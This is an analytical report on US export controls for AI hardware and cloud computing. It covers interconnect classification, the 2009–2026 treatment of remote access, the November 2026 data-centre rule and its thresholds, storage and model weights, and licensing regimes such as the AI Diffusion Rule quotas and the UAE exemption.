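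The entry closest to AI clusters is 4A003.g, in the computer category. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections of more than 2 gigabytes per second per link. BIS, then called BXA, once raised this limit from 0.08 to 1.25 gigabytes per second. Even the present limit is far below current network speeds, since an 800 Gbit/s port carries 100 gigabytes per second, 50 times the limit.

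The entry nevertheless covers little equipment, because its notes exclude network cards, passive parts such as cables, and the internal connections of a computer. The last exclusion makes NVLink hard to classify. The links in a rack of 72 GPUs are internal, and therefore exempt, if the rack counts as one computer, but external if it counts as 18 servers. The chip rule doesn't cover a switch sold separately. Each switch tray in a Vera Rubin rack does some arithmetic, but Tom's Hardware gives its speed as 14.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of only about 115. BIS also dropped its interconnect limit for chips in 2023.

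The Entity List and a special foreign direct product rule restrict what Huawei can buy, including chips for its network equipment, while other laws restrict what it can sell. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) describes a 2018 law that generally bars US government agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from certain companies linked to China, including Huawei. In 2022, American regulators stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in the United States. These sales bans are meant to prevent spying and sabotage, and they do not limit the networks Huawei builds for AI developers in China.

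In March 2026 the Trump administration confirmed that it was considering new export rules for the most advanced AI chips and networking hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, would have gone through a simplified process. Larger orders would have needed a licence, and buyers of 200,000 or more would also have had to invest in American data centres. The article gives no thresholds for networking hardware.

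BIS had not adopted these tiers by 5 December 2026. A worldwide system based on order size would have made the country-by-country requirements in BIS's November rule largely unnecessary.

### Whether interconnects deserve their own entry

The case for a separate control is strongest for the switches inside a rack. They have few uses other than joining AI chips, and few companies make them. They would also be fairly easy to define. A Vera Rubin GPU has nine times as much bandwidth inside the rack as outside it, so BIS could set a limit between the two without restricting ordinary data-centre networks. BIS took the same approach to HBM. Such a control could also make it harder to build a powerful machine from chips that each fall below the limits for chips.

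Equipment for links between racks is much more widely used. Epoch AI puts the price of a Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switch, which can handle 128 links of 400 Gbit/s, at about $20,000. Cloud companies use such switches for all kinds of work. Huawei also sells data-centre switches, so controls on switches, like controls on transceivers, would hurt American suppliers more than Chinese buyers.

Slower links have also proved a weak barrier, as DeepSeek's training run on H800s showed. Google's results suggest that software can reduce the need for bandwidth by far more than DeepSeek required. In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s, while conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s. This method reduces traffic between groups of chips, but each group still needs fast internal links such as NVLink. However, a growing share of AI development needs less communication. In reinforcement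 learning, for example, a model produces many trial answers and learns from the best ones, and separate groups of chips can generate these answers with little communication between them.

Even a narrow control on rack switches would have a limited effect. Most of these switches ship inside racks of controlled chips, which already need a licence under 4A090. The control would mainly affect Chinese companies that want to connect their own chips with American switches, and Huawei, the largest of them, no longer needs to. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend chips with Huawei's own optical links and makes up for slower chips with a larger network that uses more power. An entry for rack switches sold separately would still be reasonable, because it would cost exporters little and could slow Huawei's smaller rivals. Controls on particular users are a better way to restrict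 Ethernet switches, transceivers and long-distance fibre.

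## Controlling cloud computing and cloud storage

Renting a computer over a network involves no delivery, so for almost 18 years American officials treated it as largely outside the export rules.

### Why renting computing power was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules applied to firms that rented out computers for storing customers' data or running their programs. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 that the service itself was not subject to the EAR, because a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends in data, the provider's machines process it, and the customer gets back the result. Even if that result was controlled information, BIS said, the provider was not its exporter, because the customer had decided to send it and benefited from doing so.

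A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. After October 2022 an American cloud company needed a licence to ship an A100 to Shanghai, but it could let a customer in Shanghai use thousands of A100s in Virginia or Tokyo.

The opinion set some limits. Giving the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual was still an export. Americans also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly help certain countries' work on missiles or anyone's work on chemical or biological weapons. But the company had told BIS that providers could not see which applications their customers ran, so few providers would have that knowledge.

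BIS also declined to apply an existing remote-access restriction to cloud computing. A licence exception for exported computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers, in person or over a network. The agency decided the restriction was impractical in a cloud, where software moves each job to whichever machine is free and nobody can tell which machine served which user.

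Two later opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same reasoning. In the first, from January 2011, BIS did not require a provider to get export licences for foreign technicians who might see customers' controlled data while running its network. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with programs that customers use on a server without downloading them. Since the program never leaves the server, BIS found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government and the program contained encryption that would have needed a licence if downloaded. The export lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that this opinion completed the guidance on how companies could legally sell cloud computing and storage across borders without export licences.

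The reasoning suited ordinary business software, where the customer gains little beyond the use of the program, but it suits AI training less well because the customer can download and keep the trained model. In May 2025 BIS warned that existing controls could require a licence for chips going to a foreign cloud provider that would train models for Chinese companies, but only if the supplier knew that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

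### What a provider can see and stop

The opinions left open whether the cloud should be controlled, and some researchers thought it could be controlled better than chips. Heim and Egan (2023) made this case to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, after the agency asked for advice on the subject. (Infrastructure as a service means renting out computers rather than finished software.) The table summarises their comparison.

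| What the government wants to control | Chips sold abroad | Computing rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, with no direct control over resale | The provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction |
| User | Known at the sale, then lost from view | The provider can keep checking identities |
| Use | Invisible after the sale | The provider can see how much computing each customer uses |
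| Later changes | None | The provider can limit or stop access at any time |

Cloud providers already record usage for billing, so they could measure it without inspecting a customer's data. They charge by the chip-hour, which is easy to convert into a number of operations. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the American executive order of October 2023, would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million, too large for any provider to overlook.

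Heim and Egan modelled their scheme on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. They describe it at greater length in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify the identity of anyone using more than a threshold amount of computing, keep records, report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department and refuse large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List. They would also give the department regional totals every six months, so that it could notice if many smaller Chinese orders were adding up to a large amount.

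A customer could evade such a scheme by dividing a large job among several providers. Heim and Egan suggested that providers could detect this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the rest of either list. This would work if the customer used the same name each time. A customer could defeat it by setting up a separate company for each provider, unless the identity checks uncovered the common owner.

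They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they feared it would reduce American providers' market share, push China to build its own capacity, and send customers to countries with fewer rules. They also argued that waiting was safe, because the United States would probably be the first to build the next generation of models and see the dangers, and could then cut off access quickly. In 2023 they did not think existing models posed a large enough risk to justify strong restrictions.

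Later events have weakened that last premise. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in which an AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic, whose agent the attackers misused, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Heim and Egan's standard, the case for wider restrictions is now much stronger, although their point about customers moving elsewhere still holds.

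In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive tested the claim that providers can cut off use. It required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. The directive concerned finished models rather than rented chips, but a chip provider could also easily stop its service for everyone, and would need to have identified its users beforehand to stop it only for the right people.

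Cutting off access also does not undo finished work. A Chinese developer that loses access to its chips on the last day of training still has the last version of the model it downloaded. A provider can therefore hinder a developer most by cutting off access early in a training run, when the provider knows least about the customer's purpose.

### Attempts to change the rules before 2026

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that took up part of the banking idea. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Providers would also have had to report when a foreigner trained a large model that could be useful for cyber attacks, and BIS could have restricted certain accounts. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

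The proposal was mainly meant to collect information, and most foreign customers would have kept their access. The reporting threshold, set in the executive order, was also high, at 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of that. A foreign customer could have trained a similar model in an American cloud without triggering a report based on the amount of computation. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the identity checks rested on a separate order he had signed in January 2021.

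Members of Congress wanted to go further. A July 2023 bill, which Egan and Heim criticised as a blanket ban, would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. The Remote Access Security Act would instead amend the 2018 export control statute to let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, much as it regulates shipments, though BIS would still have to write the rules.

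The House of Representatives passed a version of the Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the legislation "on the way". If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

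### The rule of November 2026

BIS had no new powers over remote access, so it based its rule on its existing powers over chips. The new § 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips to a data centre that will rent them out in a certain way, but it does not regulate the rental itself. It mainly concerns third parties' data centres, because a Chinese group building its own data centre abroad already needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters test. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

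A supplier first checks whether the section covers the item. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, the related "z" entries, and associated software and technology, but not HBM sold separately. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so a covered American chip remains covered inside a foreign server.

The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership.

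For this purpose, a company is Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. Employing a Chinese citizen does not make a Japanese company Chinese. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies when a Beijing company uses a data centre through a reseller.

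A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. To find how many chips exceed this threshold, the supplier divides 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip and takes the next whole number up. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
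|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | Three racks of 72 |

The B300 figure uses Nvidia's dense 4-bit speed for the chip's rack version. The threshold is physically small, since 95 H100 servers draw just under a megawatt before cooling. As chips become faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold, unless BIS raises it.

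The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, but not how long the customer may use it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months, compared with two months on DeepSeek's own cluster. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 757 H100s about 50 years at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The rule therefore seriously hinders training the largest models, but only modestly hinders training an efficient model like V3.

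BIS says it will review applications to exceed the threshold case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to shipping the most powerful chips to China. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these less dangerous. The exemption is difficult to police, because a social media company could use the same chips for recommendations during the day and for training a language model at night. The provider's billing records would show the same number of chip-hours whether the chips were used for recommendations or training.

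### Two cases, in one building and in two

Suppose a Japanese operator has 1,000 H100s in Tokyo and rents 600 of them to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The 600 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 million, so § 744.24 requires no licence. All 1,000 chips have about 15.8 million, but the other 400 serve Japanese customers. The operator would be wise to keep the two groups separate, because if its software could move the Shenzhen company's work onto any free chip, officials might argue that the company had access to all 1,000.

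The company then asks for 200 more H100s at the operator's data centre in Osaka. These add about 3.2 million, for a total of 12.7 million. The need for a licence now depends on whether Tokyo and Osaka are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If they are, the operator has crossed the threshold. If each site runs independently, neither exceeds the threshold, even though the Shenzhen company has 800 chips across the two.

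The rule also covers later changes of use, which can count as in-country transfers. The operator must therefore get a licence before it takes the Shenzhen company over the threshold, even if the chips have been in Osaka for years and stay there. It needs the licence even if it bought the chips with no Chinese customer in mind and was not a party to the original export. If it orders new chips for the purpose instead, and the seller knows of the plan, the seller needs a licence too.

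An operator that was already above the threshold before the rule came out has a separate deadline. It must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The wording requires it to have the licence by then, so even a prompt applicant could miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

The counting rules also leave unclear how to treat a data centre with more than one Chinese tenant. BIS's explanation refers to computing supplied to "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies. If officials add tenants together, two unrelated Chinese firms with 500 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. If they count each tenant separately, an operator could fill a large building with Chinese customers using 700 chips each without exceeding it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold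 and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

### What remains open

Data centres in the United States are the largest gap. The licence requirement depends on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, all of which involve a foreign country, although BIS says that the rule applies to data centres "wherever located". If a data centre in Texas buys chips from an American distributor, the chips stay in the United States and none of these transactions takes place. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

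One argument for tolerating this gap is that American courts, inspectors and emergency orders can reach an American data centre, so the government could shut off a Chinese customer more easily there than in Malaysia. Heim and Egan wanted AI developers to stay on American clouds for this reason. But the advantage depends on somebody knowing who the customers are, and the 2024 proposal to require this information never took effect under the order that prompted its reporting duty.

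A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its order among several unrelated operators. Three contracts for 700 H100s each would give it 2,100 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Ordinary internet connections could not support conventional training of one model across the three sites, but methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo need far less bandwidth. The definition of linked data centres includes digital links, so officials might say that the customer had linked the sites itself. But each operator would see only its own part and would probably lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

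Section 744.24 does not cover chips below the limits of 3A090. A data centre in Japan could rent any number of H20s, which are good at running trained models, to a Chinese company without a licence under that section. The rule is not about Chinese-designed chips in overseas data centres, which raise other legal questions.

The older opinions also remain partly valid. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the earlier position without overturning it. Renting out ordinary computers, or advanced chips in small numbers, is still generally not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate access directly, including access to machines in the United States, without first having to find a shipment or transfer.

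### Disputes about the past and the reaction in the market

Morrison Foerster also objects to what the rule says about earlier conduct, calling several of its statements about past data centres with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable". Wiley writes that, before this rule, American export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. BIS, however, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that a licence was already necessary to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters.

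The word "for" could be read narrowly or broadly. If it means only chips that a Chinese company buys or receives, most rentals before November 2026 were lawful. If it also covers chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve one Chinese tenant, some operators and their suppliers may have broken the law without realising it. The older opinions favour the operators, since BIS had told providers in writing that they need not ask about nationality. They are a weaker defence for a supplier that helped to set up a data centre for a particular Chinese customer, because they addressed the rental service and not the earlier shipment of chips.

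In its announcement, BIS said that Treasury officials and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Commerce Department still issued the rule under its own authority. The practical difficulty is that BIS officials must now interpret definitions that others drafted and answer companies' questions about them.

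Politics affected the rule's timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics. But BIS had already said in October 2023 that it was considering controls on cloud access.

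Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. The new licence requirement for particular countries probably contributed to those halts as much as § 744.24 did. Two other reports relate more directly to remote access: data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

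If the reports are right, lenders may enforce the rule more effectively than officials do. A bank financing a data centre on the strength of a five-year lease to a Chinese tenant now has to consider whether BIS will license the tenant, and it can refuse the loan without proof of a violation. The drawback is that operators may turn away Chinese customers who are well below the threshold because those customers might expand.

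In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expected the rule to bring much more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad. The size of the increase will depend partly on whether BIS clarifies the counting rules after reading companies' comments.

### Stored data and model weights

Storage raises a different legal problem because controlled technology may cross a border. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor, 2011) described the cloud as shared computing resources that are often physically dispersed, so a chip designer in California that saves its drawings to the cloud may be sending them to a server in Ireland or Singapore. Export Law Blog warned that a US company that stored controlled technology on a server abroad had exported it, and that some providers, notably Google, were secretive about where their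 servers were. The 2009 opinion protected the provider in this situation but not the customer.

Encryption made the result look odd, since a scrambled file is useless to anyone without the key. Export Law Blog's *Behind Every Cloud Is Another Cloud* (2015) called it absurd to treat an encrypted file as if it were plain text. BIS changed the rule with effect from 1 September 2016. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is no longer an export if it meets these conditions:

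- The sender encrypts it end to end, so that it stays encrypted all the way to the intended recipient and no third party, including the cloud provider, has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country or Russia.

The Californian designer can therefore keep encrypted drawings in Ireland without a licence. If it knowingly gives the key to an engineer in Shanghai, it needs the same permission as it would to send the drawings. The exemption works well for storage and backup but poorly for cloud computing, because the provider's computers normally have to decrypt the drawings before running a simulation on them. The designer can then no longer rely on end-to-end encryption.

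Anyone who obtains the parameters, or weights, of a trained AI model can run it without repeating months of training. A 10 Gbit/s connection can transfer the weights of a trillion-parameter model in 27 minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, therefore added the weights of some advanced models to the control list as entry 4E091.

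The entry covered "closed", or unpublished, weights for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It left out published weights because anyone could already download them. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain models trained abroad on advanced American chips. In principle, the rule covered cloud customers who rented chips in a third country and took the finished model home.

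BIS never enforced the rule and removed 4E091 in November 2026, so the control was never tested in practice. It would probably have mainly affected American companies, which copy their models to data centres in many countries to serve local users. These companies already guard their weights closely for commercial reasons, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement.

Since the removal, no entry on the control list specifically covers the weights of a trained model, even though BIS now restricts the chips that a Chinese company may use remotely to train one. The Commerce Department can still control particular models by issuing a directive to the developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That directive is hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion, under which letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export of the software.

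### Disk drives and the Seagate penalty

The largest American penalty involving storage was for hard disks sold to Huawei. In August 2020 BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule so that many foreign-made goods needed a licence for sale to Huawei if they were made using certain American technology or equipment. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei with hard disks, but Seagate continued and became its only source.

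Seagate argued that the rule did not cover its foreign-made drives, but BIS disagreed because of the equipment used to make them. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million over the sale of more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. The penalty was about 27 per cent of the value of the sales and was the largest stand-alone administrative penalty BIS had imposed up to that time.

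The drives were ordinary commercial products that cost about $150 each, and Seagate could sell the same models to most other companies in China. The sales were unlawful because of who the buyer was. The case shows that a control on users can restrict sales of a common product without adding the product to a control list, provided that the buyer is a large company purchasing under its own name. A university laboratory that bought 50 drives through a shop would be almost impossible to catch.

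A limit on storage capacity would be much less useful, because AI training needs little storage. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 59 terabytes of text, which fits on two 30-terabyte hard disks. Copies of the model saved during training need more space, and video takes far more than text, but a buyer can add drives one at a time. No capacity threshold would distinguish an AI laboratory from a television archive. When BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, it set the limit by bandwidth density rather than by how much data a stack could hold.

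Rented storage is even less restricted than rented computing. The 2009 opinion covered storing data as well as processing it, and the November 2026 rule applies only to advanced computing items. Seagate needed a licence to sell Huawei a disk drive, but a cloud provider that already owned such a drive could generally rent Huawei space on it without one.

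## Deciding who gets a licence

Once a chip is on the control list, officials have to decide who may buy it. They can refuse everyone, judge each application, set quotas, approve trusted data centres in advance, or exempt a country. The United States has tried all five since 2022.

Refusing licences is the easiest policy to administer. Under the presumption of denial that applied to most advanced chips for China from 2022, officials rarely had to decide whether to believe a buyer's promises. But exporters seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, so the government learns little about who wants the chips and why. Refusing every buyer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would also cut off many harmless customers, so for such countries BIS has looked for a policy between refusing everyone and approving everyone.

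### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, where licences were still normally refused. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier and received a quota.

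Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 49,900 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. The same quota would have covered about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 B300s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the quota.

The country quota covered only buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not approved in advance. An approved company received its own allowance, and its purchases no longer counted against the host country's quota (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). By the end of 2027, one such company could have installed about 320,000 H100s in a single country, more than six times the quota shared by all the unapproved buyers there.

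A quota limits the damage from mistakes. Officials do not need to work out which Malaysian buyers will pass chips to China, because even if all of them did, China would gain no more than the quota. But BIS gave every middle-tier country the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more than Malta, with about half a million. The tiers also divided the European Union, whose members normally trade as a single market. Suppliers warned that customers who reached the limit would turn to Chinese chips.

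BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how well the quotas would have worked. But the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty over parts of it that restated earlier BIS guidance.

### Approving data centres in advance

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence for each order. BIS started the programme in 2007 for civilian companies in China and India, and added a version for data centres in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule then split the data-centre version in two:

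- Universal status was for companies from the top tier and covered data centres in many countries. A holder had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.
- National status covered one country at a time. Companies from anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 could apply.

The security conditions covered the company's ownership, staff, supply chain and defences against cyber attacks. Data centres also had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government applies to cloud services holding its unclassified data. The owner of the chips had to apply, even if another company owned the building, guarded it or ran the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted applicants to identify those companies and said it might require written assurances from them. This was sensible, because a guard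 or network administrator can defeat the owner's precautions.

Pre-approval lets officials examine a data centre once, in depth, instead of reviewing a new application for every shipment. It favours large companies, which can afford the security work. It also makes a company's investment depend on a status that BIS can withdraw. In August 2025 BIS revoked the validated status that had let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American chipmaking equipment into their Chinese factories, effective at the end of that year. Both companies had already spent billions of dollars on the factories and had to go back to applying for licences.

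### The exemption for the UAE

Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets three kinds of buyer in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.
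- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. G42 had used Huawei equipment and had promised to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Becoming American would bring the two companies more directly under US law, but the chips would remain in the Gulf.

The exemption covers only a list of buyers, and everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

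BIS justifies the exemption by citing the two countries' military ties, the UAE's own export controls and the presence of an American export control officer there. These are reasonable grounds for trusting the Emirati government, but weaker grounds for trusting individual companies. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and, unlike the validated end-user programme, does not specify a security standard for data centres. The end-use controls still apply, so G42 would need a licence under the remote-access rule to rent a large volume of computing to a Chinese company.

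### Chips for China, case by case

The January 2026 rule for China and Macau covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares five chips against these limits, using the manufacturers' published speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes |
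| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule expressly covers chips less advanced than the H200, which includes the H100, a chip with the same TPP and slower memory. Some summaries leave out the H100, perhaps because the rule names the H200 as its example. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is only 81 points below the TPP limit.

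A chip below both limits qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter meets the other conditions. One condition caps sales to China at half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales and therefore an allowance of zero, so Nvidia could not repeat its H20 strategy. The cap stops growing once American customers move on to newer models.

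The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips match their stated specifications. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. No military user may use the chips, even remotely.

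The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, and for Chinese companies' offices and data centres abroad. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to travel through the United States before it can go to Shanghai under the more lenient policy.

### The government's share and the H200 sales

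Routing the chips through the United States also gave the government a way to collect money from the sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold to China, including the H20. When President Trump announced in December that he would allow H200 sales, he raised the share to 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers.

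The first deliveries took more than seven months. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported them at the end of August. iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a reposted news item, cites unnamed sources who said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had reportedly approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer, but only small batches were arriving. An American licence was also not enough by itself, because Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

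Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s. The sales were only 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. A 25 per cent share of them would be about $600 million.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, so a Chinese company may still have American permission to buy H200s that Nvidia won't supply. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned the week before. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised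 doubts about the future of the licensing deal between Washington and Beijing. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, says in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that national security is causing "major changes in our marketplace".

### Headquarters and ownership

The 2023 headquarters test treats a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary as Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips from the end-user controls into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then nearly undid the test by accident when it said it would not enforce that requirement.

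The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test still applied, but it came more than a year after that announcement. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia Blackwell processors, such as the B200, without the necessary licences. Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators may keep using and servicing the chips they have until further notice, provided they otherwise follow the rules.

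The suspended Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List terms to firms at least half owned by listed companies, adding the owners' stakes together. It would cover a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. The suspension matters mainly for ordinary equipment, which the headquarters test does not cover. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can often buy disk drives or standard network switches that its parent could not, as long as the goods are not meant for the parent.

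On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China, following trade talks with the United States, announced the same day that it would keep its own controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months. The matching dates suggest that both governments are using the suspensions as bargaining terms. Unless the Bureau acts again, the affiliates rule will take effect in January 2027.

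### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The headquarters test does not catch a locally owned company that buys chips and passes them on. The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is meant to close that gap. It exempts American companies and their subsidiaries, and it gave some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

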